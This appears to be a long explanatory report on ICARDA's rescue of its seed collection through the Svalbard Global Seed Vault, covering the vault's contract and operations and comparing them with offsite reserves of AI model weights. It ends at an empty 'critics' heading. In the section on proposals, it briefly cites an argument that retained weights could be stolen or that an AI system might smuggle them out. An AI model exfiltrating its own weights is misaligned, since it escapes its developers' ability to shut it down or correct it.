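# The Svalbard Seed Vault, ICARDA's 2015 withdrawal, and offsite reserves of AI model weights

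## Seed banks, backup copies and model weights

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a large collection of crop seed near Aleppo until the Syrian war cut its staff off from the site. From 2015 it rebuilt the collection in Lebanon and Morocco from copies it had stored in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in Arctic Norway. It was the first depositor to withdraw seed from the vault. An AI model's weights, the files that make it work, can also be lost through accident, war, bankruptcy or seizure, and a few people have begun to ask who should hold spare copies and where. Whether the seed case helps them depends largely on how seeds differ from files.

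### What a genebank keeps

A genebank, or seed bank, keeps living seed samples of crops and their wild relatives and supplies them to breeders and researchers. Breeders search the samples for traits that modern varieties lack, such as drought tolerance or resistance to a new disease. Each distinct, numbered sample is called an accession. Barley from one village and barley from the next valley might be separate accessions, because they may carry different genes even if they look alike.

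Many accessions are landraces, varieties that farmers shaped over generations by saving and resowing their own seed. Others are wild plants related to crops. Maysoun Saleh, who heads the department behind Syria's national genebank, says in *البنك الوراثي في سوريا*, a report by the Syrian state news agency SANA, that wild plants have a broad genetic stock that helped them adapt to local stresses. She says approved commercial varieties have a narrow one and suffer more when conditions change.

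A genebank that loses such samples usually cannot collect them again. A landrace exists only as long as somebody sows it, so it disappears from a district once the farmers there switch to bought seed or flee. In Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025), growers in north-eastern Syria describe markets full of vegetables from foreign seed, and some farmers displaced by the war lost seed that their families had resown for generations. Some of ICARDA's landraces and wild relatives have probably vanished from the field altogether, and a team that returned to the same places today would not find them. The collecting also took a long time. ICARDA's first mission dates from 1977, and the collection draws on more than 90 countries, according to ITA (2026), an Italian trade news service that summarised a Syrian report.

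Genebanks usually keep samples in two collections. Staff open the active collection often to supply users and leave the base collection untouched for the long term. SANA reports that Syria's national genebank, which is separate from ICARDA's, keeps active samples in plastic containers at 0 to 4 °C and vacuum-sealed base samples of the same material at −18 °C, where they should last about 50 years.

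Seeds are alive and slowly die in storage, so even those that last fifty years eventually need regeneration. This means sowing stored seed and harvesting fresh seed from the plants, either to renew an ageing sample or to increase the number of seeds in it. Regeneration takes land and at least one growing season, and some species need cages to keep out foreign pollen. The new generation's mix of genes can also drift from that of its parents if the grower works carelessly or with too few plants.

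A safety duplicate is a backup sample of an accession, kept at another site in case the original is lost. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, an overview from the organisation that raises money for seed collections, lists war and natural disaster among the risks, along with the more mundane ones of power cuts, poor funding and human error. It adds that one faulty freezer can endanger decades of work. A packet at Svalbard holds about 500 seeds on average, which is enough to restart a population but far too few to supply breeders. A genebank that relies on its duplicates therefore has to grow more seed from them before it can resume normal work.

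### ICARDA and the Seed Vault

ICARDA was founded in 1976 and belongs to CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres. Its mandate is farming in dry areas. It works on barley, lentil and faba bean for the whole world, and on wheat, chickpea and grasspea for its own region. It has been active in more than 50 countries. Its headquarters and genebank were at Tel Hadya, 33 km south of Aleppo, close to where people first domesticated several of these crops.

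In mid-2012 the genebank held 141,052 accessions. The largest groups were barley (28,321), durum wheat (19,640) and chickpea (14,214). Syria Direct gives a total of 170,000 varieties, but the lower figure, which is the sum of ICARDA's crop-by-crop inventory, is safer. Syria hosted the collection but did not own it. Under the Plant Treaty, the international agreement on sharing crop seed samples, ICARDA holds it in trust for the world community and gives out samples free of charge.

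The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is a cold store inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic archipelago. As of 2026, it holds backup copies of more than 1.4 million seed samples from 134 institutions. Norway owns the vault and runs it with the Crop Trust and NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint genebank. The vault's rules allow only the depositor to take a box back.

The main dates are these:

- 2008: The Seed Vault opens, and ICARDA is among the first depositors.
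- March 2011: War breaks out in Syria.
- 2012: Armed opposition groups take over the Tel Hadya site, according to Syria Direct.
- January 2014: ICARDA sends its last shipment from Aleppo to Svalbard.
- September 2015: ICARDA loses all access to the genebank and begins its first withdrawal from the Seed Vault.
- 2017: ICARDA makes a second withdrawal and starts to send regenerated seed back to Svalbard.
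- August or September 2019: ICARDA makes its third and last withdrawal. The notice on the vault's own site, Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019), gives mid-August, and a table published by ICARDA gives September.
- December 2024: The Assad government falls.
- October 2025: ICARDA presents a programme for rebuilding Syrian agriculture at a workshop in Damascus.
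- June 2026: ICARDA has a new seed health laboratory in Aleppo and is receiving trainees at Tel Hadya again, as Food Online's *Rebuilding Agricultural Capacity In Syria Through Science And Partnership* (2026) reports.

### What model weights are

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very long calculation. The software turns text into numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, and adds up the results. For example, a single step with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 gives 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2. The software repeats this process many times, passing the results of each round to the next, and ends with a probability for every word fragment that could come next. Large models have billions of weights, and different weights give a different model even if the rest of the software is the same.

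Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training usually starts from random values. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction missed the word fragment that really came next, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

After a very large number of such shifts the developer stops, and saves the weights as files.

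The weights are therefore distinct from the training data, which is the text, images or sound that the model learned from. They are also distinct from the code, which sets out the order of the calculation. Without the code, the weights are a list of numbers with no instructions. An owner who lost the weights but kept the data and the code could train again, but would have to pay for the training a second time and would normally get a similar model rather than the same one, since training involves random choices. The data can't be recovered intact from the weights either. The programmer who writes as antirez calls DeepSeek V3, a large model whose weights are public, a "lossy compressed view of the Internet", meaning that it contains much of the content, but imprecisely and with inventions mixed in.

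Files and seeds differ most in how they are copied. A computer stores each weight as a short string of ones and zeros, and a copy reproduces that string. Anyone can check the copy with a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if even one digit does. Archivists call this a fixity check. Inside Higher Ed describes fixity checks, copies in several places and open file formats as a good foundation for preserving AI. One existing tool, darsay, stores models, datasets and source code as checksummed bundles.

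Copying a model, unlike regrowing seed, takes no sowing season and introduces no drift over generations. The host can also return a copy of the weights and still keep its own. When ICARDA withdrew its boxes of seed, Svalbard had no replacements until ICARDA had grown new seed and sent it north. But because copying leaves the original in place, the owner of a model may never notice a theft, and the thief's copy works exactly as well as the owner's.

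### Why someone might want a copy abroad

An offsite reserve is a copy kept in another place, usually under another government, so that the original's owner or successor can start again. An AI reserve would hold a model's weights and the technical data needed to use them, such as code, settings and documentation. The case for such a reserve is stronger for some of the dangers it should cover than for others.

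Accidents are the weakest reason for keeping a copy of model weights abroad, because a copy at a second site in the same country would normally protect against fire, disk failure and mistaken deletion.

War is a better reason, and the one the seed record supports directly. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reported in October 2026 that Ukraine had sent 773 samples to Svalbard, its first transfer there since the full-scale Russian invasion. Ukraine had also moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country and opened a permanent backup centre there, so it did not treat the foreign copy as a substitute for a domestic one. Data centres are large and easy to find, and an attacker with long-range weapons could presumably reach more than one.

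A company's failure poses a different problem, since the files may survive with nobody obliged to keep them. On 4 November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", a term Haggstrom quotes in *On model weight preservation*. A bankruptcy would end that promise. The problem hardly arises for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Vale, in *AI model history is being lost*, points out that people can keep hosting those models themselves, while the public loses access to a closed model when its developer retires it.

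The danger may also come from the government at home, if a ruler or group becomes entrenched, meaning that it secures power so firmly that others can hardly remove it. A government might use AI for surveillance, policing and administration, and so depend less on officials and soldiers who could refuse an order. If it also controlled every domestic copy of the most capable models, it could deny them to courts, opponents and anyone who tried to govern after it. A lawful successor could then start only from a copy held under foreign law.

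This last argument is hypothetical and has weaknesses. The ruler would still have their own copy of the weights, and may have a good formal claim to be the depositor and ask for the reserve back. The reserve also adds little if open-weight models of similar ability are already circulating. The ICARDA case offers almost no evidence on this argument, because breeders everywhere could already get the seeds at Tel Hadya on request, so no one had a monopoly on them.

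### Who has proposed an archive

The project closest to an archive of weights is in Switzerland. Internet Archive (2026) announced a new foundation in St. Gallen that will begin archiving AI models and work with the city's university on a "Gen AI Archive" led by the computer scientist Damian Borth. heise online's *Humanity's Memory* adds that the foundation wants to keep both the models and their output so that people can later understand how algorithms shaped society. This historical purpose would not require anyone to be able to restart a service. The announcement names no developer that has agreed to hand over closed weights. For its other project, on endangered archives, the foundation gives a reason that resembles Svalbard's. Internet Archive Switzerland's *Endangered Archives* (2026) cites Swiss neutrality and stability as protection for threatened collections. But it rejects "dark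 archives", meaning collections closed to the public, and a reserve of secret weights would have to be closed.

Other writers cite the Seed Vault in proposals to preserve material other than model weights. The blog Interconnected, quoted in Belshaw's *The time to prepare is now*, proposes storing a snapshot of the internet somewhere very safe as future training data, arguing that the world's data will never again be so available or so free of contamination. It names as models the Seed Vault and the Arctic World Archive, which stores GitHub's public code in a disused coal mine near the Seed Vault. World Economic Forum's *This secret vault stores humanity’s most valuable knowledge* (2019) describes the GitHub deposit. Termites' *Epistemic Svalbard* (2026), an essay written with the help of an AI model and published on a small website, proposes a dated record of what models are willing to write,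 as evidence in case developers later restrict it. The essay acknowledges that its comparison is weak because seed from a vault will grow, but nobody can regrow a model from its outputs. That objection does not apply to an archive of weights, which would hold the model itself.

A third group of proposals concerns developers keeping their own weights. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's promise and asked for practical ways to preserve access to old models as well. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how a laboratory could make its retention of models credible, since outsiders would not know if it quietly deleted a retired one. The post estimates that keeping one model for thirty years would cost about $10,000, well under 0.1% of the cost of training it. If that is even roughly right, cost is not a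 good reason to keep no copy.

The most serious objection is that keeping model weights could be dangerous. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a developer has to shut down a model in an emergency, keeping its weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. It concludes that Anthropic should not have made its promise. One reader replied that developers could keep such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox. Offline storage would address the risk of theft over a network, but someone would still have to guard the store, and a store abroad would add a second set of guards who answer to a different government. None of these writers discusses ICARDA's recovery, so any lesson from it for model weights is an inference that no published argument yet supports.

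## How the seeds left Aleppo before the seed bank was lost

ICARDA had sent most of its backup seed to Svalbard before any fighting near Aleppo. When the war broke out in March 2011, it already had more than 100,000 accessions in the vault. During the war, its Syrian team shipped another 14,363. New Lines Magazine's *From Syria to Lebanon, Saving the Seeds That Could Save Humanity* gives the same figure. All the seeds sent were copies. Solh (2016), ICARDA's director general at the time, confirmed in *How We Saved Climate-Smart Seeds from the Conflict in Syria* that the base collection stayed at Tel Hadya.

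### What reached Svalbard

NordGen's yearly reports on the vault list every deposit. The table combines its *Annual Progress Report 2012* (2013), *Annual Progress Report 2013* and *Annual Progress Report 2014*. The first row is ICARDA's holdings at the end of 2012 minus the March 2012 shipment.

| Vault opening | Accessions from ICARDA | Running total | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2011 | 102,114 | 102,114 | 88% |
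| March 2012 | 8,567 | 110,681 | 7% |
| November 2013 | 3,229 | 113,910 | 3% |
| February 2014 | 2,574 | 116,484 | 2% |

The published totals differ by eight. Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* gives 116,484, which matches NordGen's lists, while ICARDA's crop-by-crop table adds up to 116,476. Seven of the eight are in the three wartime shipments, which total 14,370 in NordGen's lists and 14,363 in ICARDA's table. A few miscounted or mislabelled packets would explain the difference, which doesn't affect the account here.

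The total sent to Svalbard equals about 83% of the 141,052 accessions in the genebank in mid-2012, or 78% of the 150,000 to which ICARDA often rounds up its collection. The last two shipments, the only ones that left after armed groups had taken the site, make up 5% of what reached Svalbard. The collection's survival depended far more on boxes that staff had packed in peacetime, although press accounts of the rescue focus on those two shipments.

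Coverage also varied considerably between crops. The next table compares ICARDA's mid-2012 inventory with its count of what it had in the vault.

| Crop | Held in Syria, mid-2012 | In Svalbard by 2014 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 28,321 | 27,561 | 97% |
| Lentil | 10,496 | 10,201 | 97% |
| Durum wheat | 19,640 | 18,887 | 96% |
| Bread wheat | 14,101 | 13,044 | 93% |
| Chickpea | 14,214 | 10,332 | 73% |
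| Pea | 6,106 | 3,796 | 62% |
| Clover | 4,584 | 1,845 | 40% |

A genebank needs enough good seed of an accession before it can spare a packet for backup, and cereals are easier to multiply in bulk than plants that need isolation cages. That probably explains part of the pattern, but not why chickpea, which mostly pollinates itself, lagged well behind lentil. The single figure of 83% also doesn't show that most of the clover collection had no copy in the vault.

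### Why the copies existed

*How a Seed Bank, Almost Lost in Syria's War* (Sengupta, 2017) describes ICARDA's deposits as standard procedure. Zakaria Kehel, ICARDA's head of genetic resources in Morocco, told Kawabata (2020), in *Saving Syria's seed bank*, that safety duplication is a pillar of genebank management, "like an insurance policy", and that ICARDA did not set out in 2008 to protect itself against political instability. Still, ICARDA had more reason than most institutes to think about war. It ended up in Syria because civil war had broken out in Lebanon, its intended home, according to The World's *In war-torn Syria, a priceless seed vault continues to hang on* (2015).

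The Crop Trust did much of the work of funding these backups and checking that they were made. According to its *2012 Annual Report*, it met its goal of backing up 75% of CGIAR's international collections in Svalbard by 2012. NordGen reports that by then the Trust had also given money, technical help or logistical support for about three-quarters of all the samples in the vault, across all depositors. NordGen applied some pressure too. Its *Annual Progress Report 2011* describes "specific follow-up" with the international centres, so that their collections would form the core of the vault's holdings. ICARDA had about 72% of its collection in Svalbard when the war began and 78% at the end of 2012, roughly what one would expect of a centre working towards the 75% goal.

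Formal performance targets for each genebank seem to have mattered less, at least at first. CGIAR's genebanks now aim to have 90% of their seed accessions in long-term storage at two sites and also in Svalbard. But CGIAR's *2012 Annual Report Genebanks CRP* describes baselines, targets and progress figures that the network was compiling in a shared online system for the first time that year, and ICARDA had made most of its deposits by then. ICARDA more likely sent the early boxes out of professional habit, helped by a campaign with a deadline and a shipping budget.

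If that is right, an offsite reserve of model weights would also need someone to fund and check the copying in years when nothing is wrong. This is an inference from one network of genebanks. Because files are quick to copy, a late rescue of weights might save more than ICARDA's last two shipments did. The owner would still have to find a host and agree terms with it, which would be harder during a crisis.

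### The accessions that were not in the vault

On the figures above, 24,576 accessions had no copy in Svalbard, and Tel Hadya was the only genebank holding 13,939 of them. ICARDA sent copies of those 13,939 to Turkey as an emergency black-box deposit, which the host stores unopened and returns only to the depositor. Svalbard and Turkey together then held copies of about 92% of the collection.

The World reports that before conditions worsened in early 2012, staff had duplicated 26,000 samples not yet stored safely abroad and moved them to Turkey and Lebanon. Martin writes in *Something Worth Fighting For*, an account on the Crop Trust's website, that the international staff took the remaining unduplicated seed with them when they left for Lebanon in July 2012. Seed that went to Lebanon might explain part of the gap between 13,939 and 26,000, but neither account includes a separate count of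 it. For Turkey, 13,939 is the safer figure because it comes from the genebanks' own databases.

The remaining 8% or so depended on older duplicates. ICARDA (2015) names several hosts: CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat centre in Mexico; ICRISAT, a sister centre in India for crops of the semi-arid tropics; the United States Department of Agriculture; and sites in Germany, Turkey, Lebanon and Morocco. Many accessions in the vault also had a duplicate at one of these places. According to the fuller text of ICARDA's April 2014 announcement, reposted by York University, 98% of the collection had a duplicate in another genebank outside Syria, and the last 2% was at ICARDA's relocation sites in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. The 98% presumably includes the emergency copies.

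By September 2015 ICARDA was describing its collection as 100% secured. This was true in that some copy of everything existed abroad. But the older duplicates varied in age, and ICARDA had placed them crop by crop with different institutes under different legal agreements. Rebuilding from them would have meant negotiating separately with each host, and some of the seed might no longer have germinated well. Svalbard had the largest set and the freshest seed, all under one contract.

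### Who held Tel Hadya, and who kept the power on

The war reached the station in mid-2012. According to a magazine article excerpted in Organikos' *ICARDA, CGIAR & Future Food* (2021), armed groups carjacked several ICARDA employees and shot one in the chest, though he survived. They stole vehicles in night raids and kidnapped a guard, whom they later released miles away. On the morning of 4 July, workers arrived to find "GET OUT" painted on the buildings. They packed what they could and left, expecting to be back soon.

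The international staff and their families went to Lebanon that month. Ali Shehadeh, a Syrian plant conservationist who had recently become manager of the genebank, had to work from Aleppo. Only employees from the Tel Hadya area could still reach the site. The World reported in June 2015 that there were five of them, all Syrians.

Accounts differ on who the fighters were. Agrinatura's *The Syrian Seed Bank that Keeps Operating through the War* names al-Nusra, then al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and Ahrar al-Sham, another Islamist group fighting the Assad government. A Pulitzer Center article includes the Islamic State among the groups that raided the station, which is harder to believe because other accounts date the raids to 2012 and the Islamic State announced its presence in Syria only in 2013. The same article puts ICARDA's collection at 15,000 samples, about a tenth of its real size.

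It is also unclear why the occupiers let the genebank run. Ahmed Amri, then ICARDA's head of genetic resources, told The World that the rebels understood the importance of conserving biodiversity. Agrinatura attributes it to the station's diesel generators. The region had constant power cuts, so fighters charged their phones and laptops at the station, and some of them made money on the black market in fuel. This fits better with how armed men treated the rest of ICARDA's property. Sengupta reports that its trucks and some generators disappeared and that looters ate most of its Awassi sheep, which it had bred to give more milk on less water. Amri also had good reason to be polite about the fighters, because five of his colleagues still had to get past them when he spoke. Both explanations could be true, and local staff may well have used both arguments when they negotiated their way in each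 day.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Syria's Protecting Seeds From Its War*, the staff worried more about a long power cut than about bombs or guns, because it would have ruined the seed in the cold rooms. In Resilience's *How a Syrian Genebank Secured Over 100,000 Seeds During Wartime* (2019), Shehadeh says that keeping the rooms at −20 °C and 0 °C took 5,000 litres of diesel a week, and that he and his colleagues had to hunt for it every week. The article contains errors, including the year of ICARDA's first deposit in Svalbard, so his figures are best read as rough recollections.

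Martin writes that the genebank's local employees, with help from nearby villagers, continued to send seed from Aleppo to users around the world until, by 2015, this had become nearly impossible.

### How the wartime shipments travelled

The same local employees prepared the last two shipments to Svalbard. Shehadeh says the 30-minute drive between Tel Hadya and Aleppo had become a journey of nearly 40 hours, because drivers had to zigzag through the countryside to avoid militia checkpoints.

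The seed was tested and certified in Aleppo. It then travelled to Damascus and left the country as air freight with an international courier, according to New Lines Magazine. The government held Damascus, and the exporting country's authorities normally issue plant-health certificates, so ICARDA presumably needed the government's cooperation as well as the fighters' permission. None of the accounts explains how it kept both.

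After that the journey was routine. NordGen arranges the flight from Oslo to Longyearbyen, Svalbard's main town. A security company and the airport management screen the boxes there, and the governor's police guard them on the way to the vault.

The vault normally opens only a few times a year, on scheduled dates, and depositors must get their boxes to Oslo within a seven-day window before an opening. NordGen arranged extra openings for ICARDA to suit the security situation around Aleppo. The November 2013 opening looks like one of these, since NordGen lists only one other depositor, an agricultural research centre in Nigeria, compared with six in March 2012 and seven in February 2014. ICARDA's boxes arrived on 21 November. In *Out of Syria* (2020), the people who carried them into the vault recall that the shipment had left Syria only a few days earlier.

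ICARDA and its partners kept the operation out of the press until the last shipment was safe. ICARDA then announced it in a press release on 22 April 2014, *Ensuring our future with diverse food supply*. The operation was only partly secret, because NordGen's April 2013 report had already listed the March 2012 shipment, with the depositor's name and the number of boxes (32). NordGen also routinely updated its public online database straight after each deposit. Militias near Aleppo were unlikely to be checking either source, and the silence did avoid news coverage while there were still boxes to move. In March 2015 the genebank's team received the Gregor Mendel Innovation Prize, a plant-breeding award, for its work.

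### Records and the herbarium

Breeders can do little with seed unless they know what it is and where it came from. For the accessions in Svalbard, that basic information left Syria as a side effect of the deposit rules. NordGen requires an electronic inventory detailed enough to identify every sample before each shipment. It stored these inventories on servers in Sweden and backed them up daily, including to a machine in another town.

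The inventories left out some of what ICARDA knew about its seed, such as the results of decades of field trials. Agrinatura reports that staff retrieved important data during their daily visits to Tel Hadya, but it does not specify which data. None of these accounts describes a transfer of the full database. ICARDA must have saved at least the core of it, because it later produced a crop-by-crop inventory of what it had held in Syria in 2012.

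The herbarium had no backup. It held 16,000 dried and pressed specimens of wild cereals and legumes from across the Fertile Crescent, and curators use such specimens to check a plant's identity. Shehadeh had to abandon it when the staff left in July 2012. Colleagues later packed it into dozens of metal filing cabinets and trucked it to a safe house in central Aleppo, where Agrinatura considered its survival uncertain. At least part of it survived. When Sengupta visited ICARDA's station at Terbol in Lebanon in 2017, Shehadeh had thousands of its folders stacked in a windowless office. The scientists also got a few of the sheep out.

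## The Seed Vault: its building, its contract and its critics

ICARDA sent its boxes to a vault that Norway had built only to store backup copies of seeds. Nobody breeds, tests or grows seed there. Depositors get free cold storage and a contract that sets out who may withdraw the boxes.

### The building

The vault was modelled on a store in an abandoned coal mine on Svalbard, where the Nordic Gene Bank, later part of NordGen, began to keep backup seed in a steel container in 1984. According to *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (Asdal 2025), the permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year) held the container at −3 to −4 °C without cooling equipment, electricity or regular checks. Åsmund Asdal, who coordinated the Seed Vault for NordGen from 2015 to 2026, writes as an insider. Other genebanks liked the idea, but a shared store had to wait until 2004, when the Plant Treaty came into force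 and gave countries a legal framework for one. Norway made its offer that year and built the vault in 2007.

The entrance is on a mountainside above Longyearbyen airport, 130 m above sea level. An 80 m tunnel leads to a cross hall with doors to three chambers, each 12 m wide and 27 m long. Asdal gives the depth of the whole structure as about 130 m, while NordGen's *10 year technical and financial report 2007* on the Svalbard Global Seed Vault puts the vault 120 m inside the mountain. Between 40 and 60 m of solid rock covers the chambers. Machines cool them to −18 °C, the recommended temperature for long-term seed storage.

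Depositors dry the seed and seal it in foil packets with a middle layer of aluminium, which keeps out moisture. They label each packet inside and out and pack the packets in sealed boxes, at most 60 cm long, which are stored on ordinary warehouse shelves. The packing rules recommend at least 500 live seeds for a varied sample and 300 for a uniform one, ideally enough to regrow the accession three times. Each box also contains a list of its contents, and NordGen now adds a strip of film with the same data because paper and databases may not last as long as the seed. It has estimated that microfilm stays readable for at least 500 years.

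The vault normally has no staff on site. Statsbygg, the Norwegian state's property agency, monitors it from an office on Svalbard, and NordGen staff travel north when it opens. Visitors have had to stay outside since 2018.

Asdal gives the capacity as 1.5 million samples per chamber, or 4.5 million in all. But the first chamber was full in 2020, when the vault held only about a million samples, so three million may be a more realistic total. That would still be ample, because NordGen's ten-year report put the 880,000 samples then in store at more than 40% of the distinct accessions in the world's genebanks, which implies a world total of at most about 2.2 million.

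### Water in the tunnel, and the effect of a power cut

The designers had planned for earthquakes, a rising sea and explosions outside, but during the first summers rain and melting snow from the hillside leaked into the entrance tunnel. Pumps in the lower part of the tunnel handled the water until October 2016, when heavy rain brought in more than ever before, though it did not reach the seed chambers.

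The incident, along with forecasts of a warmer Svalbard, persuaded the Norwegian government to replace the tunnel with a watertight one, which it finished in 2019. The project also added more surveillance and a separate building for new cooling machines. The state paid for the tunnel, but neither Asdal nor the vault's official website gives the cost.

If the power failed permanently, the chambers would slowly warm from −18 °C towards the temperature of the surrounding rock, −3 to −5 °C. The seed would stay frozen but age faster. The vault would still be colder than a normal active collection, which genebanks keep just above freezing. ICARDA's staff at Tel Hadya had no frozen ground to keep their seed cold without power, which is why they spent so much effort getting diesel.

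It is less clear how long the seed would last in those conditions. In *Purpose, operations and organisation*, the vault's operators say only that the permafrost would keep the seeds cold "for a long time". The old mine container still holds experimental samples at permafrost temperature. In 2020 NordGen also began a hundred-year experiment inside the vault, in which it will test seed of 14 crops for germination every ten years. Asdal expects a warmer climate to raise the electricity bill but cause no worse problems. A warmer mountain would presumably also protect the seed less well during a long power cut.

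### What the vault holds

The official totals for 2026 differ slightly. Crop Trust's *New Countries and a New Crop Mark First Seed Vault Deposit* (2026) reports ten depositors at the February opening and a total of 1,386,102 samples afterward. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's website gives twelve depositors and a total of 1,387,038. In June, eleven genebanks added 15,387 samples, bringing the total to 1,401,285, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026).

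The June total is 204 lower than the Crop Trust's February figure plus the June deposit. Niger sent exactly 204 samples in June, and the February and June announcements both name it as a new depositor. So the Crop Trust probably counted Niger's seed early. If it did, the Crop Trust's February total is the better of the two.

The latest deposit was on 13 October 2026. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports more than 16,000 samples from 21 genebanks, which should bring the vault's total to more than 1,417,000. More than half of the new samples came from six CGIAR centres.

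That deposit included 773 samples from Ukraine. Interfax-Ukraine says that Ukraine has now transferred material representing about 10% of its national collection of 154,300 samples. If that figure refers to Svalbard, it conflicts with the vault's records. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2024* lists 2,782 samples from Ukraine, so the new total would be 3,555, or about 2% of the collection.

At the end of 2024, international centres owned 56% of the samples in the vault, and national genebanks and universities owned 40%. Depositors include institutes in both Koreas, in Russia and Ukraine, and in Israel and the Palestinian territories. By then, only two depositors apart from ICARDA had asked for samples back. NordGen withdrew three barley samples and a Swiss institute withdrew seven of rye, both to grow fresh seed.

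### Who runs it and who pays

Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food is legally responsible for the vault. An agreement between the ministry, NordGen and the Crop Trust divides the work. NordGen deals with depositors, handles the boxes and keeps the public database. The Crop Trust contributes money and helps poorer genebanks multiply and ship their seed. The ministry approves the budgets and rents the building from Statsbygg. The three parties first signed a ten-year agreement in March 2007. Their current agreement, also for ten years, began on 1 July 2017 and will need renewing by the middle of 2027.

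NordGen's part of the work cost only SEK 3.5 million in 2024, a little over €300,000, or about 23 euro cents per stored sample. The ministry contributed 52% of that year's income, the Crop Trust 45% and NordGen 3%. These figures leave out the building, its power supply and its repairs, which Norway pays for, so the Crop Trust's share of the whole cost is well below 45%.

An international panel meets every couple of years to advise the ministry. Cary Fowler, representing the Crop Trust, chaired it for the first decade. The chair of the Plant Treaty's governing body now has that job, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's page *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. The panel can recommend changes, but the ministry decides whether to make them.

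Svalbard also has an unusual legal status under the Svalbard Treaty of 1920, which recognises Norway's sovereignty over the islands. Article 9 forbids Norway to set up naval bases or fortifications there or to use the islands for war. This ban gives an enemy less reason to attack Svalbard, although it would hardly stop one that had decided to. Norway guards the vault with locks, surveillance and the governor's police.

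### The Plant Treaty and seed held in trust

The Plant Treaty set up the Multilateral System, a common pool of crop seed. Countries that join agree to give breeders and researchers access to the samples on standard terms. Anyone who receives seed signs a material transfer agreement, a contract with rules on intellectual property and on sharing the benefits.

Article 15 of the treaty covers the collections of international centres such as ICARDA, which cannot join it as countries do. ICARDA holds its seed in trust on the basis of this article. It must keep the seed available to users and cannot treat it as private property.

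The treaty's governing body endorsed the Seed Vault in 2007 and receives a report from Norway every two years. According to FAO, the vault accepts only seed from the Multilateral System, seed held under Article 15, and seed that originated in the depositor's own country. A country outside the treaty can therefore back up its own crops. Ukraine's plant institute, for example, signed a deposit agreement in 2009, but Ukraine did not join the treaty until August 2026.

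### The Deposit Agreement

Every depositor signs the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement*, a standard form that NordGen signs on the ministry's behalf. By the end of 2024, 134 institutions had signed it. The latest published version appears to be the revision of 28 January 2013, with a packing annex updated in 2016. ICARDA signed an earlier version in 2007 or 2008. After the advisory panel recommended rewording one article, the ministry restructured the whole agreement to make it clearer. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's ten-year report, the revision did not change the terms, so existing depositors did not have to sign again.

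Clause 3.1 requires that seed matter for food and farming, already have a duplicate in another genebank, and be available to other users. The Svalbard copy is thus a second backup, after one that the depositor can reach more easily. The ministry can waive these conditions, and has accepted forest trees, wild plants from Svalbard and orchids from Myanmar. Norway had offered space for the orchids as a gift during a royal visit.

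Under clause 5.1, a deposit has no effect on property rights, so Norway gains none and the depositor keeps whatever rights it had. The operators' website goes further and describes the seeds as "indisputably owned by the depositing gene bank". This description fits ICARDA badly because it is a trustee.

Clause 3.3 lets the depositor withdraw any or all of its seed at any time. It must give written notice and list the boxes it wants, but it need not give a reason or prove that the original is gone. Norway then has up to a year to return them. The depositor pays for packing and shipping and handles the export and import papers, with help from the ministry. Depositors can only ask for whole boxes, which held 363 samples on average in the first nine years, so a genebank that mixes crops in one box may have to take back a good deal of seed it doesn't need.

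Under clause 4.1, the ministry may hand the boxes only to the original depositor, its "successor in title", or someone else on the depositor's instructions. A genebank under threat could use the last option to send its seed straight to a partner abroad. The boxes stay sealed unless the depositor agrees otherwise. If customs officers open a box or it arrives damaged, the ministry must tell the depositor, and any spilled seed is destroyed.

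Clauses 4.1 and 4.2 make the depositor, not Norway, responsible for checking whether the seed is still alive and replacing it when it gets old. Genebanks usually test seed from the same harvest at home and assume that the copy in Svalbard is ageing no faster, which is reasonable as long as the vault is at least as cold as their own store. A depositor that has lost its home collection can't do this, because it has no seed left at home to test. As a precaution, a genebank can store extra boxes of test seed in the vault and recall them from time to time. Eight had done so by 2024.

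Clause 4.4 lets Norway end a deposit without a set notice period if the depositor breaches the contract. Norway can also end a deposit on one year's notice if the policy of the vault or of the Norwegian government changes. Norway sets both policies, so a depositor is guaranteed only one year's protection if Norway changes its mind. The ministry would have to pay to return the seed. This risk is tolerable for a genebank with a working cold store, but one in the middle of a war might have nowhere to store the returned seed.

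The contract runs for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless either side objects at least six months before the term ends (clause 5.4). For institutes that signed in 2007 or 2008, the second term ends in 2027 or 2028. There is no sign that Norway or any large depositor wants to leave, but the clause does not cover what happens to the boxes if one does.

Clause 6 makes Norway liable for damage to the seed only in cases of negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and then only for the cost of packing and shipping new samples. The depositor would have to pay for growing them, which would be the main expense. A genebank that wanted more protection would need further copies elsewhere.

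Disputes go first to negotiation and then to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organization (clause 7). Norwegian law governs the contract, which creates no rights under international law, so a depositor's government cannot treat a breach of it as a treaty violation. This limit is probably also useful diplomatically, since it lets Norway store seed for an institute in Taiwan, for example, without taking a position on Taiwan's status.

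### The critics

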